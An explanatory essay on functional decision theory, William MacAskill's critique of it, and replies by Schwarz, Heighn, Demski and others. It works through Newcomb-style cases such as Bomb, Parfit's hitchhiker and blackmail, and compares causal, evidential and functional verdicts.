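# MacAskill's critique of functional decision theory and the replies to it

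## Functional decision theory and its reception by philosophers

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what each option will lead to. Most decision theorists agree that a rational agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Philosophers disagree about which probabilities to use when something in the world is correlated with the agent's choice but not caused by it. The two standard answers are causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a third, functional decision theory (FDT).

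Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed functional decision theory (FDT) outside academic philosophy, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California. The theory has many adherents on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, but few if any among academic decision theorists. The best-known attack on it is *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, which the philosopher William MacAskill posted on LessWrong in September 2019. MacAskill argued that FDT has absurd implications, that it leaves most cases undecided, and that nobody has shown that its followers do better than anyone else. People were still arguing about the critique in the summer of 2026.

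### The three theories

Under causal decision theory (CDT), you choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you choose the act that gives the highest expected utility when you treat it as evidence about the world, so a correlation between act and outcome counts even if the act doesn't cause the outcome. Under functional decision theory (FDT), you choose the output that would be best if your decision algorithm gave it everywhere that algorithm runs.

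Yudkowsky and Soares write all three as rules for picking an act *a*. Let *x* stand for what the agent has observed, *V* for the utility of the outcome, and E for the expected value under the agent's probabilities *P*. The agent picks the *a* that maximises:

- EDT: E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)
- CDT: E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The vertical bar means "given that". An EDT agent supposes it has learned that it did *a*, and updates on this as it would on any other news. The *do* comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, and it requires a graph, *G*, whose arrows show what depends on what. To evaluate do(ACT = a), the agent sets its act to *a* directly, changes whatever lies downstream of the act in the graph, and leaves the rest alone. In a CDT agent's graph, all the arrows are causal.

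FDT keeps this surgery but performs it on a different variable, which represents the output of the agent's own decision function. Arrows lead from that variable to everything that depends on the output, including the agent's act and, for example, a simulation of the agent that somebody ran last week.

The formulas also differ in where they put the observation *x*, and this difference is the source of much of the later dispute. In CDT's formula, *x* comes after the conditioning bar, so the agent rules out every state of the world inconsistent with it. In FDT's formula, *x* appears only as an input to the function. The agent considers what would follow if the function returned *a* on input *x*, and still takes into account worlds in which *x* never occurs.

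Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation behind the extra arrows subjunctive dependence, which holds between two events when both depend on the output of the same function. Their example is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, yet if one shows 7336 you can be fairly sure that the other does too. If both calculators happen to be pink, the colours are not subjunctively dependent, because if one owner had bought a green calculator, the other's would still be pink. An agent playing a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin is in the same position as one of the calculators working out the sum. An FDT agent cooperates because it cannot picture its own reasoning ending in "defect" while the twin's identical reasoning ends in "cooperate". A CDT agent defects because its choice has no causal effect on the twin's.

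An agent using functional decision theory has to reason about what would be true if a function gave an output that it does not in fact give, which is mathematically impossible. Philosophers call this kind of supposition a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfying account of how to reason with counterpossibles, and they assume that the agent already has the right graph.

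### Newcomb's problem and its relatives

The theories agree whenever an agent's act correlates only with its effects, but differ when somebody has predicted the act. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put $1,000,000 in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. She has already gone when the agent chooses whether to take only box B or both boxes.

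An EDT agent calculates that if it takes one box, B is full with probability 0.99, so its expected payoff is $990,000. (The paper mistakenly gives $999,000 here, but gives the correct figure for the same calculation under FDT two pages later.) Taking both boxes has an expected payoff of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000, so the agent takes one.

A CDT agent cannot change what is in box B. If B is full with probability *p*, taking only B is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. So the agent takes both, the predictor predicts this, and the agent usually leaves with $1,000.

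An FDT agent calculates the same expected values as the EDT agent, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, but only if the prediction depends on the agent's algorithm. When the agent imagines its decision function giving "two boxes", it must also imagine the predictor's model of that function giving "two boxes", and so it imagines an empty box.

In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills B if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing two full boxes, and the agent does see two full boxes. CDT and EDT agents take both, since they can see that this gets them $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. The FDT agent takes only B, because it considers what its function should output on the input "full". If the output is "one box", the predictor foresees it 99 times in 100 and the agent gets the million; the other time, the agent finds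 B empty and takes the $1,000. The expected payoff is $990,010. If the output is "two boxes", the agent gets $1,001,000 the one time in 100 that the predictor is wrong and $1,000 the other 99, for an expected payoff of $11,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is the same problem as Parfit's hitchhiker, where intuitions tend to favor the opposite answer. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy will take the agent to the city only if it will pay her $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival. She cannot enforce the deal. CDT and EDT agents would not pay, because they would have nothing to gain by paying once they were safe. The driver can tell, and leaves them in the desert. An FDT agent would pay, so it gets the ride.

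EDT also seems to give the wrong answer in the smoking lesion problem. In this problem, smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer, while people without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and survival at $1,000,000. The EDT agent refrains because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. CDT and FDT agents smoke because the lesion is not based on a prediction of their choice. Yudkowsky and Soares think the example is badly confused, because if EDT agents never smoke, smoking cannot correlate with the lesion among them. They would prefer that philosophers stop using it.

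"Cheating Death in Damascus" uses XOR blackmail as a case against evidential decision theory (EDT). A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest, reliable predictor writes to say that he sent the letter if and only if exactly one of these is true: there are no termites and the homeowner will pay him $1,000, or there are termites and she won't. An EDT agent pays, because paying would show that the house has no termites. Agents following causal decision theory (CDT) or functional decision theory (FDT) refuse, because paying has no effect on whether there are termites.

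| Problem | CDT agent | EDT agent | FDT agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomb's problem | takes both boxes | takes one | takes one |
| Transparent boxes, both full | takes both | takes both | takes one |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, once in the city | keeps the $1,000 | keeps the $1,000 | pays |
| Smoking lesion | smokes | refrains | smokes |
| XOR blackmail | refuses | pays | refuses |

Only FDT recommends giving up money in the transparent-box and hitchhiker cases, where the agent already knows how things turned out. Most of the philosophers' objections to FDT are to verdicts of this kind.

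### Schwarz's review

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed the paper for a philosophy journal after it had already been revised once. He recommended major revisions and resubmission, but the editors rejected it. In 2018 he took the unusual step of publishing his complaints in *On Functional Decision Theory*, partly to explain why the theory "has a hard time gaining traction in academic philosophy".

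In the post, Schwarz separates the question of whether FDT is wrong from the question of whether the paper should have been published. On publication, Schwarz grants that the paper makes a significant point but faults its clarity, its arguments, and Yudkowsky and Soares's grasp of the literature. One complaint is that they often depart from the plain English meaning of "what would happen if". If box B stood open and empty in front of you and you took only that box, you would get an empty box, yet they often write as though you would find a million in it. Schwarz advised them to drop every claim about what would happen if the agent did something, and to talk only about what would be the case if FDT had a certain output.

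This matters because the paper borrows a theorem of the philosopher James Joyce, which derives expected-utility maximisation from more basic constraints on preference, and Schwarz doubts that the theorem carries over. Joyce's proof assumes that when you suppose an act, the act happens in the supposed situation. In FDT, it does not always happen. If FDT's output is "refuse to pay blackmailers", then probably nobody blackmails you, and you never get to refuse. Schwarz also finds no mention of two earlier proposals that FDT closely resembles, by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier. He further doubts that anyone knows how to reason from a mathematical falsehood.

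Schwarz's case against the theory itself rests on two examples. In Blackmail, you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep it secret for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer predicts people's reactions extremely well, though not perfectly, and you are certain that you will never face such a situation again. Schwarz thinks that you should obviously pay. An FDT agent refuses because agents who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz considers this irrelevant: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He adds that this is not much of an objection, since neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

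In October 2022 a commenter on the blog objected that an FDT agent will pay a small enough demand if the blackmailer is fallible. Suppose the blackmailer reads people correctly with probability *p* and threatens only those who look like payers. An agent whose algorithm outputs "refuse" faces ruin with probability 1 − *p*, and an agent whose algorithm outputs "pay" loses the demand with probability *p*. If ruin is as bad as losing $100,000 and the demand is $1, refusing is better only when *p* is above 100,000/100,001, or about 99.999%. Against a blackmailer who is right 99% of the time, the FDT agent pays the dollar, as other agents do. Schwarz accepted that the answer depends on the blackmailer's reliability but kept the example, since some blackmailer is reliable enough. He is correct, but the example has to be more extreme than it first appears.

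Other readers said that the scenario could not arise, because nobody blackmails an FDT agent. Schwarz answered that it could, because the blackmailer makes mistakes. Another reader argued that your decision determines whether you are in the situation. Schwarz replied that how a situation came about is generally irrelevant to what you should do in it, and asked for an argument to the contrary.

Schwarz agrees that being someone who refuses blackmailers can be an advantage, but proposes changing what the agent wants. A CDT agent with enough pride will expose the blackmailer rather than pay, and one that cares enough about its twin will cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Heighn, who defends FDT on LessWrong, compared this to fixing a weak chess program by redefining which positions count as won. The comparison is fair if the question is how to solve the problem as stated, but Schwarz was asking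 how to build an agent that does well in a world like ours.

### Procreation

Schwarz's other example goes further, because more than the agent's own disposition is at stake. You are deciding whether to have children, which you know would make your life miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT, and you would rather exist miserably than not exist. If FDT's output were "don't procreate", there is a significant chance that your father would not have had you. So FDT's output is "procreate", and you make yourself miserable for the sake of having been born, even though you already have been. A CDT agent in your place would stay childless and live well.

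Heighn replies that the comparison is unfair. The father in the story follows FDT, so only the FDT agent's existence depends on its own decision, while the CDT agent exists whatever it decides. If the father followed CDT instead, the result would be reversed. The FDT agent could stay childless and happy, and the CDT agent would probably never have been born. Heighn proposes a neutral version, Procreation*, in which your father followed whatever theory you follow. FDT agents then live miserably, and most CDT agents never exist. Since agents are stipulated to prefer a miserable life to none, FDT does better in this version.

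The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog debated this at length with Heighn, and answered in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* that when a world is rigged so that rational agents get worse outcomes, being rational may not benefit them. Perhaps so, but if bad outcomes do not count against a theory, then the FDT agent's miserable life in Procreation does not count against FDT either. That leaves only FDT's verdict in the example, which is still odd. Heighn's variant, Procreation*, does not make it less odd. It answers the claim that FDT agents do worse, but it does not explain why somebody who already exists should accept a miserable life for the sake of existing.

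Readers of Schwarz's blog objected to the set-up. One argued that if the father faced the same choice, his existence depended on the grandfather's decision, and so on back, leaving the first ancestor with no reason to have children. Another said that nothing in the story makes the father's own existence depend on his choice, so he would have stayed childless and the story contradicts itself. Schwarz replied that the example says only that you have *reason to believe* your father faced the same choice, and that CDT and EDT handle this without paradox. Schwarz was willing to be corrected about FDT, but wanted to see someone apply the theory rather than make "hand-wavy" remarks about entanglement. In the same reply, Schwarz partly attributed FDT's poor standing among academics to the "hubris with which it is usually defended".

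### Publication and the head count

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presented the theory in a leading journal, the *Journal of Philosophy*, in its May 2020 issue, along with new counterexamples to rival theories. It sums up the theory with the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." Ben Levinstein is an academic philosopher, and the article engages with the existing literature much more closely than the 2017 paper does.

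The most striking case in *Cheating Death in Damascus* is Death on Olympus. Death, who predicts perfectly where you will be, tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is worth $1,000 to you. Dying on Olympus gets you a conversation with the gods worth $1,501, so dying there is worth $500 after the fee, while surviving there leaves you $1 down. A CDT agent treats Death's location as fixed, and wherever he is, either city beats the mountain. So the CDT agent picks a city, dies and gets nothing, while the FDT agent climbs and gets $500. The EDT agent also climbs, and the paper uses a different case, XOR blackmail, to argue against EDT. The paper also concedes that a full statement of FDT needs an account of counterpossibles and an account of when two algorithms are similar, and that nobody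 has yet supplied either.

Some later academic work on FDT cites the two informal critiques. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* lists FDT's counterintuitive results as one challenge to the theory, citing the posts by Schwarz and MacAskill, and then concentrates on counterpossibles.

In June 2026, Bentham's Bulldog claimed in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that no academic decision theorist holds functional decision theory (FDT). The post originally allowed for one, Levinstein, but Bentham's Bulldog later corrected it. A University of Illinois profile calls Levinstein a proponent of FDT "(on some days)", which suggests that such a count deserves little weight. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that people should distrust a view that nearly all the relevant experts reject after considering it at length.

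One commenter on LessWrong objected that this counts only people who write for philosophy journals and leaves out philosophers at AI companies and independent research organisations, many of whom accept some version of FDT. That claim is an impression, as is the count of zero. The words "at length" are easier to challenge, because in 2019 MacAskill could point to only one public discussion of FDT by an academic decision theorist, Schwarz's blog post, and little has been published since.

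The number of supporters also depends on whether one counts those who hold related views. In the 2022 post *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz groups FDT with Fisher's disposition-based theory and a theory that Christopher Meacham has considered, and notes that Wolfgang Spohn has endorsed committing oneself in advance to taking one box. Schwarz also reports that many undergraduates who take one box in Newcomb's problem come to agree, after some discussion, that their reasoning applies to transparent boxes too. But almost no one in philosophy departments accepts FDT itself as Yudkowsky and Soares state it.

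### How MacAskill came to write

MacAskill wrote his note at the suggestion of the researcher Carl Shulman, who wanted academic philosophers and the LessWrong community to understand their disagreement without either side spending much time on it. MacAskill acknowledged that he had written it quickly, apologised for sloppiness and missing references, and said he was not much of a decision theorist. The note criticises the 2017 paper, though MacAskill had also read a version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Abram Demski, who works on decision theories of this family, commented on a draft and later posted a reply below the note, which includes parts of that exchange.

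MacAskill objects that functional decision theory (FDT) sometimes requires an agent to take an option it knows is worse, such as a box with a live bomb in it. He argues that FDT agents would take both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, and that a tiny change in a predictor can reverse what FDT recommends. He also argues that there is no fact about which algorithm a physical process is running, and that the claim that following FDT yields the most utility is vague and, on any precise reading, implausible.

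## The Bomb case: should you take a box you know will kill you?

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* bases the first of these objections on a case called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of you to see which box you would take. She put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that you would take Right. She gets this wrong once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. You have a happy life, you are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your behaviour again.

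A CDT agent takes Right, because Left would kill it and Right costs only $100. An EDT agent also takes Right, because it has seen the bomb and, given that evidence, taking Left means it will die. An FDT agent asks what its algorithm should output on seeing a bomb in Left. If the output is "Left", then the simulation almost certainly gave "Left" too, so the predictor planted no bomb and the agent lives and keeps its $100. If the output is "Right", the predictor planted the bomb and the agent pays $100. So the FDT agent takes Left, even when it sees the bomb there.

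MacAskill thinks FDT's choice of Left violates a principle any plausible decision theory must respect, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain what state the world is in and what each option yields should take the option with the highest utility. Expected utility is a tool for handling uncertainty, and the agent in Bomb has none. It knows that Left will kill it and that Right will cost it $100 but leave it alive.

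Someone might object that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact, even the presence of a bomb in plain view. MacAskill answers that your evidence has probability 1, and that a similar principle about near-certainty would also work. The second answer is enough, because taking Left looks no better if you are only 99.9999% sure that the box contains a bomb.

### The best policy by the prior

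FDT's defenders mostly accept that it takes Left, but they object that MacAskill judges the choice by the wrong probabilities. You can compare two policies before the predictor has done anything. Always taking Right costs $100, while always taking Left costs nothing unless the predictor errs, in which case you die. If dying is as bad for you as losing *D* dollars, the expected cost of always taking Left is *D* × 10^-24 dollars. That is less than $100 whenever *D* is below 10^26, which is about a trillion times the world's annual economic output in dollars. If *D* is 10 million, for example, the expected cost is $10^-17.

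Said Achmiz also suggested a mixed policy, in an argument with Heighn in the comments on Heighn's 2021 defence of FDT. You take Left if it is empty and Right if Left has a bomb in it. This hardly helps. If the predictor forecasts what you do when you see a bomb, she predicts Right and puts a bomb in Left, so you pay the $100 in all but one case in 10^24.

Achmiz also refused to put any finite value on staying alive. Heighn pointed out that an FDT agent with those values would take Right too. Such an agent would have trouble doing anything else, since nearly every action carries some risk of death.

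Demski thinks a decision theory should be judged from the prior, by the expected utility it earns under the probabilities that define the problem. Updateless decision theory (UDT), an older relative of FDT, uses this standard and follows the policy that is best under the prior, whatever it has since observed. Demski compares this to drawing the problem as a one-player game, with branches for everything that might happen. Judged from the start of the game, the best complete strategy includes taking Left on the branch where you see a bomb. You can reject that strategy only if you also require your play on each branch to be the best available once you have reached it.

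Demski adds that the predictor's failure rate, which the Bomb case requires, is itself a fact about the prior. If you remove the predictor and specify only that Left contains a bomb and Right costs $100, the problem is unchanged for CDT and EDT but completely different for FDT, which then takes Right.

On this view, someone who takes Left and burns is like a gambler who made a good bet, with odds of a trillion trillion to one in their favour, and lost. Vaniver, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, likened MacAskill's argument to calling the victims of a plane crash morons for boarding the plane.

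Neither comparison is quite fair to MacAskill. The gambler has already lost the money and the passengers can't get off, but the person looking at the bomb can still avoid it by paying $100. As Achmiz points out, if you had to choose before anyone opened the boxes, Left would be a sensible gamble and your death would be bad luck. The comparisons work only if you already believe, as MacAskill doesn't, that the choice in front of the bomb is part of that earlier gamble.

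Vaniver's other example is better, because the loser still has a decision to make. A good predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin, her $2 against your $1. If you lose, you can pay or back out. If you win, you can demand your $2, but she pays only if she predicts that you would have paid had you lost. An agent that pays when it loses can expect ½ × $2 − ½ × $1, or 50 cents a bet. An agent that backs out can expect nothing, because she won't pay it either. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, the loser should back out, since paying costs a dollar and brings in nothing. So an agent that follows the principle makes no money from a bet in its favour if the predictor can tell what it would do.

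This counts against the principle, although it doesn't refute it. MacAskill can agree that it is better to be someone who would settle up, and still say that settling up is irrational once you have lost. Under FDT, agents consider everything connected with their decision, including what would have happened to them had things gone otherwise, while under other theories they consider only the effects of the act. Vaniver concedes that this step needs an argument, and thinks nobody has yet given one as convincing as it should be.

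Other commenters objected that Guaranteed Payoffs also tells you not to pay in Parfit's hitchhiker, where many people think you should. Achmiz would pay the driver and also take Right in Bomb, arguing that the hitchhiker gets to live in return for $1,000, while the person who takes the bomb gets nothing. MacAskill's principle doesn't make this natural distinction, since the hitchhiker at the cash machine is just as certain of the payoffs and is better off keeping the money. Anyone who would pay the driver has to give up the principle as MacAskill states it and find another reason for taking Right.

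A commenter called gjm tested Achmiz's position with a hypothetical loan. Bob will lend you $1,000 if he is sure of getting $1,100 back in a year. There is a tiny chance that by then you will need that $1,100 to save your life. In one version, you let Bob's friends implant a device that kills you if you don't repay him. In the other, they can read your character, and Bob lends only to people who would repay him even if it killed them. Achmiz saw no advantage in being that kind of person, and said that "pay up or die" is different from "pay up and die". But as gjm replied, if you do turn out to need the money, you are dead either way. The remaining difference is that the borrower with the device has no way to survive, while the other borrower could have kept the money and lived. That difference matters if you think rationality is about choosing well among the options you have, but not if you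 think it is about how you can expect to fare overall.

### One decision made twice

Heighn defends taking Left by arguing that you make the decision twice, first in the predictor's simulation and then in front of the boxes. If Guaranteed Payoffs applies at all, Heighn says, it should apply to the first decision, when choosing Left virtually guarantees that you live for free, because an agent whose algorithm outputs "Left" almost never faces a bomb.

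Achmiz kept asking what you should do if you see a bomb anyway. Heighn eventually answered that they would take Right. Heighn reasoned that the bomb shows the simulation took Right, and that you can't give a different answer from your own simulation, just as two calculators can't give different answers to 2 + 2. But Heighn still called Left the correct decision, and Achmiz could no longer tell what the two of them disagreed about.

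Heighn's answer would be fine if the predictor never made mistakes, because then nobody who takes Left would ever face a bomb. But MacAskill's predictor can make mistakes. If an agent that reliably follows FDT sees a bomb, the predictor has made one, and the agent takes Left and dies.

Vladimir Nesov blamed the way MacAskill tells the story, because readers assume that the imagined situation is real, and in FDT it need not be. A program that takes any text and returns 0 or 1 has a definite answer to the text "green sky" even if nobody ever runs it on that text. Similarly, you have a definite response to seeing a bomb, and a predictor can examine that response, and you can ask which response is best to have, without supposing that there is a bomb. Achmiz replied that a response that never happens is not a response. Nesov has the stronger argument, since the predictor in Bomb acts on how you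 would respond to seeing a bomb, even if you never see one. But this explains only why the response matters to the predictor, not why someone who really is looking at a bomb should care.

Nate Soares wrote that if someone tells you to assume you see a bomb, you should deny it and say, "I see no bombs, and lose $0." He said he has confidently denied things far more probable than one in a trillion trillion. When he imagines taking Left, he also imagines that the predictor foresaw it and planted no bomb, so the scene described almost certainly never happens. Soares added that there are two consistent ways to work out what would happen if you took Left, that people have intuitions of both kinds, and that no argument would make a CDT agent want to switch to FDT's way. Achmiz replied that the reasoning behind the denial read like "moon logic".

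The denial is reasonable when choosing a policy, because it ignores a risk of only 10^-24, but it doesn't help anyone who can see the bomb. Schwarz had already heard the same argument from readers who said that nobody blackmails an FDT agent. His answer, that the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, works here too.

Another commenter, dxu, gave a stronger argument for the denial. If the predictor shows her prediction to an agent that always does the opposite, she will always be wrong. An FDT agent in Bomb acts like this, since it reads "Right" and takes Left. So if she really is that accurate about every kind of agent, she can almost never show an FDT agent a bomb. But she could have built a perfect record by dealing only with agents that do what she writes in her note, and that record would be no evidence of how well she predicts you.

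JBlack, in the same thread, concluded that an FDT agent should take Right in Bomb as MacAskill wrote it, because the predictor's stated failure rate may not hold for agents like you. This matters because, if death is as bad as losing $10 million, Left is the better policy only if the predictor misjudges agents like you less than once in 100,000 times. MacAskill could easily fix this by adding that the stated failure rate holds for you.

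### What the simulation sees

A more serious gap is that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated version of you sees. Suppose it sees an empty Left box. It takes Left, because that is free, so the predictor should leave Left empty. If you now see a bomb, she has made a mistake, and your response to the bomb didn't affect what she did. FDT then recommends Right, as the other theories do. It recommends Left, as MacAskill claims, only if she was predicting what you would do on seeing the bomb and the note.

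But if the simulation sees everything you see, you can't tell whether you are the simulation. The 2025 post *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* bases its defence of FDT on this uncertainty. MacAskill says that an FDT agent takes Left "in the full knowledge" that it will burn, but the post argues that the agent doesn't know this. If you are the simulation, taking Left harms nobody and leads the predictor to leave the real box empty.

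*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* compares Bomb to a case called Identical Rooms. Someone flips a fair coin, puts you to sleep in one of two identical rooms depending on how it lands, and wipes your memory of the result. When you wake up, you can take a box that contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking the box is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100, or $4,950. It makes no sense to ask whether you should take it if the coin landed tails, because you can't know that it did. According to the post, asking what to do given that the bomb is real is the same mistake.

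This reply depends on how the predictor works. One reader of the post imagined the predictor analysing your brain instead of simulating you. FDT still recommends Left, but you no longer have much reason to think that you might be a simulation. You could argue that any model accurate enough to predict a conscious person must itself be conscious, but that is a big assumption.

The reply also fails for anyone who cares only about their present self, as a commenter pointed out below MacAskill's note. Such a person can reason that if they are the simulation, they will stop existing as soon as they choose, so the choice makes no difference to them. If they are real, taking Left will burn them to death, so they should take Right. This problem doesn't show up in Identical Rooms, because the person who takes the box in the heads room keeps the $10,000, whereas in Bomb the benefit of a simulation taking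 Left goes to someone else.

UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness. It assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, which don't mark which person is "me", so an agent that follows it has to care about its copies. The commenter, who was otherwise sympathetic to UDT, thought a version of Bomb was therefore a good objection to the theory for humans, who plausibly have such selfish values, but not for AIs, which nobody needs to build that way. Somebody replied that even a selfish person would want to commit to taking Left before opening their eyes. The commenter agreed, but had no answer to a selfish person who says they never made that commitment and are now looking at a bomb.

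The note also makes it harder for the predictor to be as accurate as the problem says she is. A reader of *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* supposed that she leaves a note with probability *p* and that a note is truthful with probability *q*. If an agent does the opposite of whatever a note says, every truthful note makes her prediction false, so *pq* has to be below 10^-24 for her to keep her stated failure rate against every agent. She can't always announce her predictions honestly and still be almost always right. In the versions this reader worked out, the best policy was to take Left if there was no note and Right if a note said that she had predicted Right, which means the agent never knowingly takes a bomb.

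A 2026 rewrite called Bomb*, by a LessWrong writer sympathetic to FDT, removes these complications. It has no note and doesn't mention a simulation. The predictor forecast what you would do in exactly this situation, with a bomb visible in Left, and her failure rate applies to that forecast. Taking Right now means spending hours cleaning up glitter instead of paying $100. An FDT agent can't make her wrong just by defying her. If it would take Left on seeing a bomb, she predicts that and leaves the box empty, and she is right about what it would have done.

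Judged by the prior probabilities, Left is still the better policy for anyone who would accept a 10^-24 chance of death to avoid an afternoon of cleaning. The writer accepts that an FDT agent who sees the bomb takes Left and burns, and defends the choice as keeping a commitment the agent would have wanted to make. MacAskill's objection therefore still holds after the repairs to his example.

### What remains in dispute

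Once the case is clearly described, both sides agree that FDT takes Left, that this is the better policy by the prior, and that someone who sees the bomb will live if they take Right. They disagree about whether the rational act is the one that the best policy prescribes. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, Bentham's Bulldog says that nearly all of Heighn's replies rest on a single error. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* lists as the first disagreement whether what it is rational to do can differ from what type of agent it is best to be. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it can, and FDT's defenders disagree.

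Neither Guaranteed Payoffs nor Demski's standard settles this, because the first already assumes that you should judge an act by what you know when you choose, and the second that you should judge it by the prior. But you can compare the results of following each. If you hold to Guaranteed Payoffs, you make nothing from Vaniver's bet, and a driver who can read you leaves you in the desert. If you hold to the prior, then in a possible but extremely unlikely case you burn to death to save $100.

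Defenders of the prior also have to say which prior they mean. Vaniver says that an FDT agent does well from the "natural" starting point, but not from every possible starting point. In Bomb, the natural point is clearly just before the prediction. In Schwarz's Procreation, it would have to come before the agent was born, and it is much less clear why anyone should choose from that point.

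## When does a prediction depend on your decision?

In Bomb, the predictor simulated you, so her prediction fairly clearly depends on your algorithm. Most predictors have much less information about you. MacAskill's next objections concern these predictors, and whether FDT has any principled way to determine which predictions subjunctively depend on your decision.

### Scots and the English

With the usual sums of money in Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent takes only box B, or "one-boxes", whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* points out that the predictor could be this accurate without modelling your reasoning. She might know that Scots tend to one-box while the English tend to take both boxes, or "two-box", and check only which you are. She might know how you have acted before, or have painted the transparent box your favourite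 colour so that you will struggle to leave it behind. Because none of these predictors is running your algorithm, FDT seems to treat the match between prediction and choice as mere correlation, and so to two-box as CDT does. MacAskill concludes that FDT two-boxes in the vast majority of Newcomb problems, even though the intuition in favour of one-boxing was supposed to motivate the theory.

FDT's defenders mostly reply that you should two-box in these cases. Vaniver says you should one-box if the predictor relies on something you control by deciding, and otherwise take both boxes for the extra $1,000. Suppose she fills box B for every Scot and for nobody English. An English person then gets $1,000 for taking both boxes and nothing for taking only box B. One commenter pointed out that EDT might also recommend two-boxing here, because if you already know your nationality and the predictor's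 rule, one-boxing gives you no new evidence about box B. In that case CDT, EDT and FDT all agree, so the example isn't a problem for FDT in particular.

But MacAskill could replace nationality with something you can't check. In a version from Bentham's Bulldog, some people have a gene that correlates heavily with two-boxing, and the predictor looks only for the gene. If you don't know whether you have it, one-boxing is good news, so EDT recommends it. FDT still recommends two-boxing, because your decision has no influence on your genes. So FDT's supporters can't defend one-boxing merely by pointing out that one-boxers end up rich, since one-boxers end up rich here too.

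MacAskill thinks it weakens their position more than that, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. That is true of the case for EDT, but Yudkowsky and Soares argued from examples involving twins and calculators, in which one computation determines two results. Someone persuaded by that argument can consistently two-box in the gene case.

Demski concedes part of the objection, agreeing that FDT seems to two-box more often than we would like and that formal models of similar theories go wrong when the agent can simulate the predictor. Demski treats avoiding such failures as a requirement for a finished theory, but also doubts that one-boxing is right against very weak predictors. In the transparent-box problem, FDT one-boxes although the choice is no longer evidence about the money. We should also expect some opposite cases, where the choice is evidence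 about the money but FDT two-boxes.

Demski also suggests that a prediction based on nationality might depend slightly on your decision. Say you are a Scot who two-boxes, partly because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. When you imagine your reasoning leading you to one-box instead, perhaps you should imagine the same for the other Scots who read it. That would be a shift among a tenth of Scots, though it might not be enough to change what the predictor expects of you.

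### A cause that grows into a predictor

MacAskill then imagines a physical cause, S, which resembles the lesion in the smoking lesion problem. S gives people a tendency to one-box and also determines whether there is money in box B. An FDT agent two-boxes, since nobody is predicting anything. In the next case, S affects the money only through another agent, who looks at S and fills the box if S will make you one-box. MacAskill presumes that an FDT agent would now one-box. He asks why it should matter that the influence passes through another agent, and whether that agent has to understand what she is doing. He also imagines a series of cases in which S itself gradually becomes more complicated and more like a predictor. At some point FDT's recommendation must switch, and he finds it very implausible that a tiny change in the physical make-up of S could change what you ought to do.

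Heighn replies that agency is irrelevant. An agent who merely looks at S isn't computing what you will decide, so FDT two-boxes whether or not she is there. Vaniver agrees, because S still comes before your decision in the graph, so changing your output there changes neither S nor what she reads from it. This answers the first version. But Heighn goes too far in saying that the gradual series contains no jump either. If S ends up as a working simulation of you, FDT two-boxes at the start of the series and one-boxes at the end, so its advice changes somewhere in between.

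Demski and Vaniver accept that the advice switches but don't see a problem. If the price of the more expensive of two hotels keeps falling by imperceptible amounts, at some point you will abruptly change your mind about where to stay. Demski says any theory that maximises expected utility has such abrupt switches, and adds that CDT's advice can flip when an agent becomes slightly more confident about what causes what.

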